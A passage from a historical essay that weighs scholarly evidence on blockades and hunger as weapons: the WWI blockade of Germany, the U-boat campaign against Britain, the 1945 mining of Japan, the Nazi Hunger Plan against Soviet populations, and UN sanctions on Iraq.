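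Kramer separates the external causes of Germany's food losses, which reduced imports, from internal ones, such as shortages of farmhands, horses, and coal for moving and processing food. He judges that the internal causes were probably larger. He thinks the blockade and the wider economic war caused at most half of the external loss, and he blames the rest mainly on Germany's decision to fight its own suppliers. If external causes accounted for about 28 per cent of the lost food, as in the table, the blockade and the wider economic war accounted for at most about 14 per cent, or one-seventh.

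That is probably too low, because without a blockade Germany could have replaced a good part of its Russian and British Empire supplies. A country that loses one supplier can buy from another if its ships can get through, as Britain did when it shifted its purchases to North America. The United States supplied about 40 per cent of Germany's wheat imports in 1913 and stayed neutral until April 1917. Argentina and the Dutch East Indies sold oil-seeds and never joined the Allies. Payment would have been difficult but not impossible, since Germany ran a wartime trade deficit of 11.1 billion gold marks, about as much as it had spent on imports in all of 1913. A fair estimate of the blockade's share of the food loss seems to be a fifth to a third, including feed and fertiliser.

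Kramer also uses Russia as a test. Russia had been a major food exporter, yet its cities were critically short of food by 1916 because the army had taken men and horses, the railways had broken down and rationing had failed. This is good evidence that mobilisation alone could cause urban hunger, but weaker evidence that the blockade did little in Germany, because Germany had been importing food.

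### Steel, coal and oil

Hunger would have hurt the German army most directly by slowing the factories that armed it. By October 1918 German steel production had fallen to 80 per cent of its level in early 1914, and iron production to 60 per cent. Some historians blame the blockade for this fall, an explanation Kramer calls nonsensical. Germany had plenty of coal and limestone and a good deal of iron ore, and high-grade ore kept arriving from Sweden throughout the war, although it cost scarce foreign currency.

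In August 1916 the iron and steel producers told the army that they had enough raw materials but too few men to increase output. By then two-thirds of the industry's original workforce was at the front. The army still wanted more steel, and that month it launched the Hindenburg Programme, a plan to increase munitions production dramatically. The extra traffic overwhelmed the railways, and coal ran short across the economy in the winter of 1916–17. This was the turnip winter, and the transport crisis left cities cold as well as hungry.

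Despite this, arms production held up for most of the war. In August 1918 Germany still had enough steel for munitions. It had trebled its output of metals such as copper and aluminium, and its stocks would have lasted at least another year of munitions production. The steel industry was close to collapse by October, when scrap metal ran out and ore deliveries from Lorraine dropped sharply, but by then the army had lost.

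Hunger must have reduced workers' output, but Kramer attributes the fall in productivity to the replacement of skilled men with prisoners, women and youths, and he doesn't estimate how much hunger added. The extra rations for heavy industry also protected the workers who mattered most to the army, but left less food for other civilians.

The blockade probably hurt the German army more through fuel than through food. Germany had to import 90 per cent of its oil, most of it from the United States, and the blockade stopped most of the overseas supply. Romania's oilfields, which Germany occupied during the war, made up only some of the difference, partly because British engineers had sabotaged the wells. By autumn 1918 the army was short of petrol, lubricants and rubber. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army group, warned in October that the air force would be grounded within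 two months if Romanian petrol stopped coming. Kramer concludes that shortages of oil and industrial raw materials did more than food shortages to shift the military balance. The blockade was only part of the reason for those shortages.

### Did hunger break the home front?

Hunger could also have defeated Germany politically, by making civilians refuse to keep supporting the war. A cut in the bread ration set off factory strikes in Berlin and Leipzig in April 1917, and in January 1918 hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them in munitions, struck for peace and political reform as well as better food.

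But the timing of the defeat doesn't fit this explanation very well. The blockade was tightest in 1918, after the United States had joined it, yet Germans had more to eat than in 1917. Kramer credits better potato and grain harvests in 1917. In Broadberry and Vonyó's figures the grain harvest was worse than in 1916, so the improvement must have come mainly from potatoes, which recovered from 47 to 65 per cent of the 1913 crop. The weather and the state of German farms affected year-to-year changes in the calories people got more than the Allied navies did. The blockade had a clearer effect on fats and meat, which were scarcer than ever.

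Albrecht Philipp, a nationalist politician, told a parliamentary inquiry in 1927 that food in 1918 had been insufficient but noticeably better than in the turnip winter, and not bad enough to justify abandoning the war. He had a reason to play hunger down, because his party blamed the defeat on traitors at home, and starvation would have given those people an excuse.

The sequence of events is better evidence. Germany's great offensive of spring 1918 failed, the Allies counter-attacked over the summer, and on 29 September the high command gave the civilian government the job of seeking an armistice. The naval mutiny that started the German revolution came a month later. Kramer says that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision. The opposite belief comes largely from the generals themselves. Erich Ludendorff and Paul von Hindenburg, who ran the German war effort together,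 claimed that a collapsing home front had stabbed an undefeated army in the back.

Kramer is convincing about the decision itself, which followed defeats in the field. It's harder to say whether hunger at home had already worn the army down. Soldiers knew how their families were living, and Ludendorff feared by late September that the army was losing its cohesion. Nobody has measured how much their families' hunger contributed to that, compared with four years of losses.

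### The best case for the blockade

Cundy (2015), in *A "Weapon of Starvation"*, argues that historians have concentrated on the blockade's leaky early years and neglected the powerful weapon it later became. Archibald Bell finished the British government's official history of the blockade in 1937 and put German civilian deaths at more than 750,000. The government kept the book from the public until 1961, and Cundy suspects that the death toll was the main reason. Official embarrassment is not evidence that the blockade worked, and Bell's total is suspiciously close to the inflated one that the German health office produced in 1918.

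Harrison argues more convincingly that the blockade and mobilisation have to be considered together. On his figures, the drop in farm output alone would have cut the average German's food from about 3,700 calories a day to about 2,500, and the loss of imports took it down to 2,100. People can live on 2,500 calories, at least if food is shared roughly fairly. The blockade accounted for a quarter of the total drop, but it probably did more harm than that share suggests because it took calories from a population that had already lost its reserves. On this view, economic warfare and fighting reinforce each other. The Allied armies forced Germany to take men off its farms, and the navies kept it from buying food abroad to replace what those men would have grown.

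The blockade also pushed Germany toward submarine warfare. The German surface fleet could not break out, and after the inconclusive Battle of Jutland in May 1916, submarines were the navy's only realistic way of hitting back. Using them without restriction brought the United States into the war. This may have been the blockade's largest contribution to Germany's defeat, and it did not depend on hunger.

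### Germany's submarines against Britain

Britain relied on imported food far more than Germany did, so in theory it was easier to starve. Germany's first attempt to do so, in 1915, was small. It had begun the war with 33 submarines, and during the campaign Britain lost an average of 83,000 tons of shipping a month. After a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans, protests from neutral governments led Germany to limit its submarine attacks.

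Holtzendorff based his prediction of hunger and riots in Britain on a detailed calculation. He expected that if submarines sank 600,000 tons a month, fear would keep at least two-fifths of neutral shipping away from British ports. After five months, traffic to Britain would have fallen by 39 per cent. Food reserves were already low and would run out within three months.

The submarines met their target, sinking an average of 629,862 tons a month over the first four months of the campaign, from February 1917. Sir John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told the war cabinet that disaster was certain to follow. But the planners had wrongly assumed that sinking ships would soon leave people hungry. Convoys cut sinkings to below 300,000 tons a month by September, and American shipyards built so fast that from May 1918 the Allies gained more ships each month than they lost.

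Britain also managed with fewer imports. They fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917, mostly because the government chose to cut them. It banned non-essential imports, and the country put off building houses and factories, which reduced the need for bulky cargoes of timber and steel. Extra dockworkers sped up unloading. Farmers ploughed up pasture, and the wheat harvest rose from 1.6 million tons in 1916 to 2.4 million in 1918, while the potato harvest rose from 3 million to 5.4 million.

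The British government came to buy and sell 85 per cent of the country's food, and it subsidised bread to keep it cheap. In February 1917 officials asked people to limit their food consumption voluntarily. Local rationing schemes followed as queues grew, but national rationing did not begin until July 1918. Harrison notes that Britain rationed fewer foods than Germany and did it more effectively. During the war, poor households became less disadvantaged in the food market in Britain and more disadvantaged in Germany.

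Britain succeeded partly through better management, but it also had pasture to plough up and a richer pre-war diet to cut back, and it could still buy grain on credit in North America. Germany had none of these advantages by 1917. Even so, the submarine campaign is strong evidence that a blockader can meet its target for sinking ships and still fail to starve the enemy population. In November 1917 the German general Wilhelm Groener wrote that the British and French had more guns and munitions than ever.

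### Mines around Japan

In 1945 the United States came closer to shutting off an island country, Japan, with a campaign its planners named Operation Starvation. *Lessons from an Aerial Mining Campaign (Operation "Starvation")* (Sallagar, 1974), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a plan for B-29 bombers to mine Japan's harbours and straits. The mines would keep out raw materials and food, cut off Japan's forces overseas, and stop traffic between the home islands. The planners expected industry to run out of materials and the population to starve, which would weaken civilians' will to fight. In this report's terms, the campaign was meant as both denial and coercion.

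From late March 1945 the bombers flew at night, one by one, and dropped over 12,000 mines by parachute. The mines lay on the bottom in shallow water and exploded when they detected a passing ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure. Technicians could also set a mine to let several ships pass before it went off, so a channel that seemed clear might not be. The drops often missed by a mile or two, but this mattered little for mining. The campaign used less than 6 per cent of the bomber force's effort, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

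The mines did much of their damage by keeping ships in port. In the first phase they sank or disabled only 18 ships, but traffic through the Shimonoseki Strait, the main route to the home islands, fell to a quarter of normal while the Japanese waited for minesweepers. When the shortages became unbearable, Japan sent ships through the minefields anyway and lost far more. By July, traffic through the strait was less than a tenth of what it had been in March. Estimates of the shipping that mines sank or seriously damaged range from 700,000 to 1.25 million tons.

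The mines finished off a Japanese merchant fleet that other weapons had already mostly destroyed. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, reported in its July 1946 summary of the Pacific war that Japan had lost 8.9 million of its 10.1 million tons of merchant shipping. Submarines caused 55 per cent of those losses and mines only 9 per cent, but after April 1945 mines accounted for half of all ships sunk or damaged.

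Food and industry competed for Japan's remaining ships. In March 1945, just before the mining began, Japan reserved them for food and salt. Coal imports virtually stopped, and iron ore imports stopped altogether. Japan let its steel mills run down to keep people fed, whereas Germany in the First World War had protected its arms industry by letting civilians in the cities go short of food. Japan still couldn't feed its people properly. Average consumption fell from about 2,000 calories a day before the war to 1,680 in the summer of 1945, and many people got less than that because miners and other key workers got more.

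Hunger did reduce the work people could do. The Survey reported that malnutrition and fatigue had made Japanese workers less efficient, and that factories lost over 40 per cent of their working hours in July 1945, twice the share lost in 1944. But those hours also include time lost to air-raid alerts, sickness and a lack of work, and the Survey did not think a general labour shortage held production down. Most oil refineries had no oil, and most plants that processed bauxite for aluminium had no bauxite.

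The Survey estimated that, even without bombing, lost imports would have cut Japan's war production by 40 to 50 per cent from its 1944 peak by August 1945. It described the economy as in large measure destroyed twice, first by the loss of imports and then by bombing. It also said the mining should have started in December 1944. This is much stronger evidence than anything from Germany that a blockade can cripple a war economy. However, the damage came from the whole campaign against Japanese shipping, not just the mining, since war production had already begun to fall by November 1944, months before the first mines were laid.

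The Survey also judged that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. That opinion depends partly on what Japanese leaders told American interrogators after the surrender, and nobody can test it. Sallagar treats the effect on civilians' will to fight as an open question, and notes that an authoritarian government can control how people behave regardless of their morale.

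Japan surrendered before mass starvation began. The Naval Institute article cites an estimate that up to seven million Japanese might have starved if the war had lasted another year. Those deaths would probably have gained the Allies little militarily, since Japan's factories were already running out of oil, ore and bauxite.

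## Whom was the Nazi hunger plan meant to starve, and why?

In spring 1941, as Germany prepared to invade the Soviet Union, officials in Berlin planned to feed the German army and German civilians with Soviet food. They expected tens of millions of Soviet people to starve as a result, most of them in the cities and in the northern forest regions, where local farms couldn't feed everyone. Historians usually call this the Hunger Plan. It called for conquering territory and taking its food, whereas the Allied blockades and the German submarine campaign had tried to keep food out of enemy territory.

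### The lesson of 1918

The historian Felix Wemheuer writes that Nazi leaders blamed Germany's defeat in the First World War on the revolution at home in November 1918, and concluded that they had to keep German civilians fed whatever the consequences. The revolution actually followed the defeat, but the belief still shaped policy. In the 1920s, Germans of every party also commonly believed that the British blockade had killed 600,000 to 750,000 people, mainly women and children. In August 1939 Hitler told the League of Nations' high commissioner in Danzig that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany again as in the last war.

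Germany depended less on foreign food than it had in 1914. Gerhard (2009), in *Food and Genocide*, cites an estimate that Germany imported 9.8 per cent of its food in 1938–39, about half the share of 1913. But most of the countries it conquered in 1939 and 1940 also imported food, and Britain was blockading the continent again. By 1941 Germany had used up its grain reserves and cut the meat ration. Hitler demanded that civilians get their full meat ration back by the autumn.

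The army had its own reason to want Soviet food. Its planners knew they would not have enough transport to supply an advance deep into the Soviet Union. According to a paper in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the proceedings of an international congress of military historians, they gave priority to ammunition and fuel and left the troops to live off the land. The army and the Food Ministry therefore wanted the same grain, and neither needed the people who normally ate it.

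### Backe's two zones

Herbert Backe argued that there was enough food to take. As state secretary in the Reich Food Ministry, he was the most senior official below the minister and ran wartime rationing. He had spent part of his childhood in the Caucasus, and in 1941 he published his old dissertation on the Russian grain economy.

Arnold and Lübbers (2007), in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, trace how Backe came to control the planning. He persuaded Hitler that an occupation would bring large gains in food, and in February 1941 Hitler gave him a "special mission" to organise them. Backe had to keep the preparations secret even from his own minister. In early March Hitler forbade further talks between Backe and the departments of the Wehrmacht, Germany's armed forces. Arnold and Lübbers think Hitler wanted to prevent any discussion of the consequences.

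Backe's central claim was that Ukraine produced more food than it needed, while European Russia as a whole did not. In peacetime the surplus fed the cities and forest regions to the north, which would have nothing to replace it if Germany took it.

### What the officials wrote down

On 2 May 1941 Backe set out his demands at a meeting in Berlin. General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' War Economy and Armaments Office, had invited him and other state secretaries to discuss the economic side of the invasion. The only record is a single page of minutes. A Major von Gusovius of Thomas's staff initialled it, according to the Nuremberg trial transcript on PHDN, a French history website.

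The memorandum's first point was that Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all the German armed forces in the third year of fighting, which would begin that September. The second was that *zig Millionen* of people would undoubtedly starve if Germany took what it needed. The phrase means roughly "umpteen million", and historians usually translate it as "tens of millions". The translation used at Nuremberg, in Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union*, has the weaker "many millions".

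The officials wanted oilseeds and oil cake first and grain second, because fats were still the weak point in Germany's food supply. They would let a Soviet factory reopen only if it made something Germany was short of, such as vehicles, iron or textiles.

Three weeks later, on 23 May, the agricultural section of the Economic Staff East, the body that was to manage the occupied economy, issued detailed guidelines. Its officials reasoned that Russia's grain surplus depended on how much Russians ate rather than on how much they harvested. If each person consumed 220 kilograms of grain a year instead of 250, and horses got less too, the country would have almost as much to export as in peacetime. The Soviet Union had about 170 million people in 1939, so the cut in human consumption would save roughly 5 million tons a year.

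A cut of 12 per cent, shared evenly, would not have killed tens of millions of people, since 220 kilograms of grain provides about 2,000 calories a day before milling losses. But the planners expected the war to damage harvests for years, which would have made the real cut deeper, and they did not intend to share it evenly. In Poland, France and Belgium, farms and towns lay close together, and food leaked away through the black market and direct sales from farmers. In the Soviet Union the producing and consuming regions were far apart, so Germany would only have to stop shipments between them.

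| Area | How the planners classed it | What they intended |
|---|---|---|
| Black-earth south, including Ukraine | Surplus | Send its surplus to the army and to Europe; keep the heavy industry of the Donets region if possible |
| Northern forest zone, including Moscow and Leningrad | Deficit | Stop all food from the south; abandon its industry; seize livestock and flax quickly |
| Urals industrial region | Deficit | Abandon its industry |
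| Oil district south of the Caucasus mountains | Deficit | Keep feeding it, for its oil, cotton and manganese |

The officials estimated that the industrial regions they meant to abandon took 5 to 10 million tons of food a year from the producing areas. They wrote that tens of millions of people in the forest zone would become "redundant" and die or have to move to Siberia, and they admitted that the railways could not carry them there. The exception for the oil district shows that they were already sorting people by their usefulness to Germany.

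The planners presented the famine as a defence against Britain. They argued that saving the northern population with southern grain would reduce Europe's food supplies and undermine its "power to resist the blockade". They considered workers in Belgian and French factories more important to the German war effort than workers in Russian ones, so they wanted the food to go to the Belgian and French workers.

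The officials also ruled out rationing in the occupied regions, because ration cards would give people a claim on the German administration, or in Sen's terms an entitlement.

The choice of whom to starve was also racial and political. The officials noted that the highest authorities had approved the policy because it favoured Ukrainians, Belarusians, the Baltic peoples and the peoples of the Caucasus over Russians, whom they described as a permanent enemy of Germany and Europe. They also wanted to eliminate industrial competition from northern Russia, so that the south would have to buy manufactured goods from Germany and the rest of Europe.

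In June, Hermann Göring, who controlled Germany's economic planning for the war, issued the Green File, a general handbook for running the occupied economy. The Wehrmacht printed it, and a revised edition followed in July. Arnold and Lübbers point out that all the ministries contributed to the file, and that it included Backe's ideas but was less radical than the guidelines of 23 May.

Other officials were blunter in the weeks before the invasion. On 1 June Backe issued secret instructions for Germans going east, which appear in Nuremberg.media's *12 Commandments of How to Deal With Russians* (2021). The first was that "output alone is decisive". On 20 June Alfred Rosenberg, Hitler's choice as minister for the occupied east, said in a speech quoted by the history website World War II Today that he saw no obligation to feed the Russian people from the surplus territory. He called this "a harsh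 necessity, bare of any feelings".

### How many people had agreed to it?

At Nuremberg, an American prosecutor described the guidelines of 23 May as "a studied plan to murder millions of innocent people through starvation", according to the transcript on PHDN. Historians agree that Backe worked out such ideas on Hitler's instructions, but disagree about how firm the plan was and how far the armed forces were committed to it.

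In a 1999 study of occupied Belarus, Christian Gerlach argued that the German leadership adopted starvation as a policy before the invasion and then carried it out. The British historian Alex Kay built on this in 2006, comparing the meeting of 2 May with the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. In Kay's view, the officials and officers at the May meeting shared an intention to kill millions of people and were enthusiastic about it.

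Arnold and Lübbers reply that Kay gives one page far too much weight. No attendance list survives, and Kay inferred the likely participants partly from the lists for later meetings. He included Rosenberg and General Alfred Jodl, the Wehrmacht's chief of operations. Arnold and Lübbers show that Jodl was meeting Rosenberg in Rosenberg's office that day, and that Rosenberg's diary dates his talk with Thomas to 3 May. They accept only a handful of participants, including Thomas, Backe and General Schubert, the head of the Economic Staff East.

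Arnold and Lübbers also deny that the meeting decided anything. They think Backe used it to announce what Hitler wanted, and the officer taking the minutes wrote that down as the "result". Officials in Nazi Germany did not vote on Hitler's decisions. Hitler never signed the directive that would have told Göring how to exploit the occupied land, which Arnold and Lübbers explain partly by fear that the army would resist. In March, Thomas had asked whether Germany should use the Soviet economy or cannibalise it, and he preferred to use it. On 5 May he wrote a memorandum asking for more production of oil, coal, grain and vegetable oil.

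They are persuasive about who attended, and their evidence weakens the comparison with Wannsee. But they accept that Backe demanded plunder even if it cost millions of lives, and that he could only have done so on Hitler's instructions. The army's part remains in dispute, and here their case is weaker. An officer on Thomas's own staff recorded the expected deaths with no sign that anyone had objected, and a copy went to General Schubert. None of the four concerns they list from Thomas's memorandum is about the people who would starve. He seems to have opposed the plan for economic reasons.

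Johannes Hürter, a German historian of the Wehrmacht's generals, prefers the term "hunger calculus" to "hunger plan". His preference has some merit, since Kay himself wrote that the starvation policy was "merely a concept" and that the economic planners had no clear idea how to carry it out. Backe killed himself in his cell in 1947, a week after prosecutors accused him of being the plan's author, but Gerhard doesn't think his suicide shows that a plan existed.

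The officials planned a famine, though "calculus" may make it sound as if they had only forecast one. They named the regions that would get no food, chose which industries to close, and rejected the rationing that might have kept people alive. But they had no way to enforce the plan.

### Who starved

Soviet prisoners of war died in the largest numbers. The Germans had captured more than 3 million Soviet soldiers by the end of 1941, mostly by surrounding whole armies, and held them in camps with little food and often no shelter. *Kriegführung und Hunger 1939–1945* (Dieckmann and Quinkert, 2015) estimates that about 2 million had died by spring 1942 and another 1.3 million over the following three years. That matches Christian Streit's 1978 total of 3.3 million deaths among 5.7 million prisoners. Other estimates are as low as 2.8 million. Not all of these men starved. The Germans shot many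 of them, and others died of cold and disease.

Streit argued that the army deliberately made no preparations to feed its Soviet prisoners. Arnold and Lübbers consider that claim disproved, and some historians put more weight on a breakdown in supply. But the planners had expected up to 2 million prisoners in the first eight weeks, roughly as many as the army had taken in the west in 1940, and very few of the French, Belgian and Dutch prisoners had died. Poor transport can explain why some Soviet prisoners went hungry in the first weeks, but not why the army let the dying continue all winter.

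Leningrad was the deadliest place for civilians. Ganzenmüller (2011), in *Nebenkriegsschauplatz der Erinnerung*, puts the deaths from the German siege at about one million. The siege began in September 1941 and lasted almost two and a half years. In its worst weeks in late 1941, factory workers got 250 grams of bread a day and other residents got 125 grams. Some supplies came across Lake Ladoga by boat or over the ice.

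*The Wehrmacht at Leningrad* (Hurter, 2001) notes that Hitler wanted to conquer the city and destroy it as a symbol of Russian and Bolshevik power. The guidelines of 23 May had already written off its industry and food supply. The German army could have presented its actions at Leningrad as an ordinary siege of a defended city, and Ganzenmüller describes how West Germans remembered them that way for decades.

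People also starved in cities that the Germans had taken. Kharkov and Kyiv were in Ukraine, which had a food surplus, but the planners regarded people in big cities as superfluous mouths there too. By one estimate, 80,000 people died of hunger in Kharkov during the occupation. Zwangsarbeit in Berlin's *The Hunger Plan*, part of an online exhibition on forced labour, includes the testimony of a woman who lived through the first months of the famine there.

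The Germans shot or gassed most of the Jews they murdered, but they also starved many to death in the ghettos. In Minsk and other cities behind the central front, the official ration for Jews was about 420 calories a day, and the Germans barred Jews from buying eggs, butter, milk, meat or fruit. Tens of thousands of Jews died there of hunger and related causes in the winter of 1941–42. In occupied Poland, which was outside Backe's zones, the daily ration in mid-1941 was about 2,600 calories for Germans, 700 for Poles and 184 for Jews in the ghettos. Nobody could live on the Polish or Jewish ration, so survival depended on smuggling.

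The total is harder to estimate. Dieckmann and Quinkert estimate that German hunger policy killed over a million people outside the camps, mainly in the big Soviet cities. That figure probably includes Leningrad, so adding Ganzenmüller's million to it would count many of the dead twice. The historian Timothy Snyder estimated in 2010 that the Germans starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens. This is close to the sum of Dieckmann and Quinkert's figures for prisoners and city-dwellers, although their prisoner figure includes men who died in other ways. All of these estimates are a small fraction of the 30 million people the planners had expected to starve.

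### Why the Germans could not seal off whole regions

The plan depended on stopping food from moving between the south and the north, and the Germans never had enough troops to do that. Pohl (2008), in *Die Herrschaft der Wehrmacht*, estimates that the area under military administration reached about a million square kilometres, twice the size of France. The front needed nearly every soldier. In August 1941, while the battle around Smolensk continued, the army was also using soldiers to harvest crops.

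The Soviets kept the Urals and Moscow, the largest city in the deficit zone. In the towns the Germans did control, people left for the villages or bartered for food on the black market. The planners had expected the distances between regions to prevent this, but inside each region the towns were still within reach of farms, much as in Poland and France.

German soldiers weakened the policy too. Some gave food to hungry women, children and old people, often food the army had just taken. In autumn 1941 Field Marshal Walter von Reichenau, commander of the Sixth Army, told his troops that feeding civilians and prisoners who did not work for the Wehrmacht was a "misplaced" act of humanity. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* treats the order as a sign that soldiers had not been following their instructions closely enough.

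The Germans also depended on the people they were supposed to starve. Dieckmann and Quinkert emphasise that the leadership wanted to preserve the occupied population's fragile willingness to cooperate. Cutting off a large city completely risked an uprising behind the front, and by the end of 1941 the leadership had given up the idea of starving whole regions. Historians now often describe the policy that replaced it as a selective hunger policy. German administrators fed the groups they favoured and gave others too little or nothing, starting with those least able to escape. This explains why prisoners, who could not go to the villages to barter for food, died at a much higher rate than townspeople.

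Germany got some food out of its conquests, but less than Backe had promised. Gerhard cites an estimate that imports from all foreign sources, not only the Soviet Union, rose from 9.8 per cent of the food supply in 1938–39 to 14.8 per cent in 1942–43. In late January 1942 Hitler and Backe were already discussing cuts to German rations. The army also continued to rely on shipments from Germany.

### How this differed from a blockade

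A blockade can weaken an enemy only by depriving people who still work for that enemy. The Hunger Plan was aimed mostly at people who would already be living under German occupation. The planners expected them to starve after Germany had taken their factories, so the plan made little sense as a way to deny the Soviet Union tanks and other war supplies.

The hunger plan was not coercion either, because Germany made no demand that the victims could have met. During the Allied blockade of 1914–1919, the German government could have ended the hunger in Germany by accepting the Allies' terms, however harsh. Kharkov was already under German occupation, so its inhabitants could not end their hunger by surrendering.

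The plan was mainly meant to extract grain, and the planners were prepared to let the people who depended on it die. It was also tied to racial murder, since the planners counted some of those deaths, especially of Jews and Russians, as a gain. Dieckmann and Quinkert argue that it is pointless to ask whether ideology or practical need was the true motive, because racial assumptions shaped what Nazi officials thought the war required. Calculations about food made mass killing look necessary to people who had already decided whose lives mattered. The regime applied the same reasoning inside Germany, where it murdered about 200,000 patients in psychiatric and care institutions, many of whom it regarded as "useless eaters".

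Leningrad was the exception. Soviet forces still held the city, so hunger there also weakened people who could fight or make weapons, as in a conventional siege.

### Feeding those who worked

The Hunger Plan depended on a short war. If Germany beat the Soviet Union in a few months, it could close Moscow's factories, send its soldiers home to work and do without most Soviet labour. By autumn 1941 it was clear that the war would go on, and German industry was short of workers because so many men were at the front.

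Hitler had been reluctant to bring large numbers of Soviet people into Germany, but he then decided to use Soviet prisoners in the arms industry. A German memorandum from this period records that his view had "changed basically", and that only 2 million of Germany's 5 million prisoners of war from all countries were working. Its author was impressed by Soviet arms factories, which used assembly lines and many machines and needed relatively few skilled workers. More than a million Soviet prisoners eventually went to Germany as forced labourers, and from 1942 the Germans deported Soviet civilians for forced labour too.

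The decision came too late for most of the prisoners captured that year. Two million had died by spring 1942, equal to about a seventh of the 13.5 million forced labourers who worked in Germany over the whole war. Many of the survivors were too weak to work. Germany had starved a potential part of its own war economy, in the terms of the First World War blockade.

Officials tried to get round the problem by tying food to work. At a conference on 16 September 1941, according to the transcript on PHDN, Göring had set out an order of priority. Combat troops came first, followed by other troops in enemy territory, troops stationed in Germany, German civilians, and finally the population of the occupied territories. He insisted that rations in Germany not be cut. In the occupied territories, even in Ukraine, he wanted hardly any food to go to people who did not work for the Germans.

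This resembles the extra rations that workers in heavy industry got in Germany during the First World War, but the minimum was much lower. A clerk in Berlin in 1917 went short of food, while an unemployed widow in Kharkov in 1941 might get none. Tying food to work also has a flaw when rations are already low, because people too hungry to work lose the food that would have made them able to.

People who were useful to the Germans were more likely to survive. Dieckmann and Quinkert estimate that about 500,000 of the 13.5 million forced labourers in Germany died, or roughly 4 per cent, against more than half of all Soviet prisoners. The comparison is rough, because many of the labourers came from western Europe, where the Germans treated people less badly, and some of the prisoners became labourers. But the gap is very large, and part of it must be due to German employers needing their workers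 alive.

The historian Adam Tooze, whose work Dieckmann and Quinkert draw on, describes labour and food as the two problems German decision-makers kept arguing about, since every additional worker also had to be fed. By April 1942 Backe thought Russian workers needed normal rations if they were to work, but agricultural officials in his own ministry disagreed, according to his wife Ursula's diary.

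## What did sanctions do to Iraq's people and to its military power?

The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait, and ended them in May 2003, two months after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. The sanctions left food imports legal for most of that time but cut off the money that paid for them. The claim, repeated for years, that they killed half a million Iraqi children is almost certainly wrong, but they did do harm, and they probably helped to keep Iraq militarily weak.

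### A ban on selling oil

On 6 August 1990 the Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned nearly all trade and financial dealings with Iraq to force it out of Kuwait. The resolution exempted medicine but allowed food only in "humanitarian circumstances".

An American-led alliance drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a six-week war early in 1991. That ended the sanctions' original purpose, but UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991) gave them a new one. Iraq had to let international inspectors destroy its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and give up nuclear weapons work. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this, so the United States and Britain could use their vetoes to keep the sanctions in place as long as they liked. A separate ban on selling arms to Iraq had no fixed end.

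The same resolution lifted the ban on food. A seller only had to notify the committee that ran the sanctions. Other essential civilian goods could go in if no committee member objected. Iraq could now legally buy as much wheat as it wanted, but it imported roughly 70 per cent of its food and relied on oil exports to pay for it.

The oil ban was coercive, because Iraq could in principle end it by disarming. It was also a form of denial, because it kept the government short of money for both weapons and wheat.

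### Rations and the Oil-for-Food Programme

The Iraqi government began rationing food to households almost immediately. Geneva International Centre for Justice's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, a fierce attack on the sanctions, puts the 1991 ration at about 1,300 calories a day per person. Before the invasion of Kuwait, about 3,375 calories had been available. Families had to buy the rest, and a month's wages were worth between $5 and $25. In mid-1994 the government cut the ration by a third. In Sen's terms, people's entitlement to food through wages had collapsed, and the ration replaced only part of it.

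Iraq could have had relief sooner, but Saddam's government rejected the terms of a 1991 Security Council offer to let it sell some oil to pay for humanitarian goods. Sarah Graham-Brown, writing for MERIP, a research organisation that covers the Middle East, notes that foreign governments then gave little aid to the areas he controlled because they wanted Iraq to pay for its own needs. The Council made a new offer in April 1995, Iraq signed an agreement in May 1996, and the first goods arrived in 1997. For about six years, most Iraqis had neither oil money nor much aid.

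Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN-controlled account. The UN allotted 53 per cent of the money to relief for central and southern Iraq and 13 per cent to the Kurdish north. Almost 30 per cent went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait, and most of the rest covered the UN's costs. Oil sales came to over $64 billion in seven years. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, a statement by UN-appointed investigators of corruption in the programme, credits it with reversing a serious and worsening food crisis. It puts spending on food at almost $39 billion, though this probably includes medicine and other relief goods. Shortly before the 2003 invasion, British officials estimated that 60 per cent of Iraqis relied on the programme's supplies, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war.

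The sanctions committee could hold up any contract it distrusted. By August 1999 it was holding up orders worth about $500 million, mainly for telecommunications, electricity, water and sanitation. By mid-2002 more than $5 billion in supplies was on hold.

### The first surveys

Most of the argument about deaths concerns the under-5 mortality rate, the number of children who die before the age of five for every 1,000 live births. In the 1990s, Iraq's registers of births and deaths were too incomplete to rely on, so researchers asked samples of mothers about the children they had borne and lost.

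The International Study Team, a group of foreign researchers, was the first to survey child deaths under the sanctions, in the late summer of 1991. It worked independently of the Iraqi government, and most of its interviewers were Jordanian university students. The team estimated that under-5 mortality rose from 43 deaths per 1,000 live births in the five years before 1991 to about 128 in the first eight months of 1991, or 46,900 excess deaths. But those months included the bombing, two uprisings and the flight of almost two million people to the borders. In Baghdad, which was under the same sanctions but had no uprising, the rate was only 57, so fighting and flight probably caused much of the national rise. The sample was also small, with 768 deaths among 16,076 births, and many mothers gave no date for a child's death.

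The figure of half a million dead children comes from a 1995 survey of Baghdad, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ran with interviewers from the Iraqi government. *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* (Spagat 2010) reports that the survey's child mortality rate rose from 40.6 per 1,000 births in the five years before sanctions to 198.2 in the five years after. Two of the researchers, Sarah Zaidi and Mary Fawzi, applied the Baghdad rate to the whole country, attributed the entire rise to sanctions, and estimated that 567,000 children had died. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, about the half-million deaths. She answered, "we think the price is worth it", and later regretted not having challenged the number.

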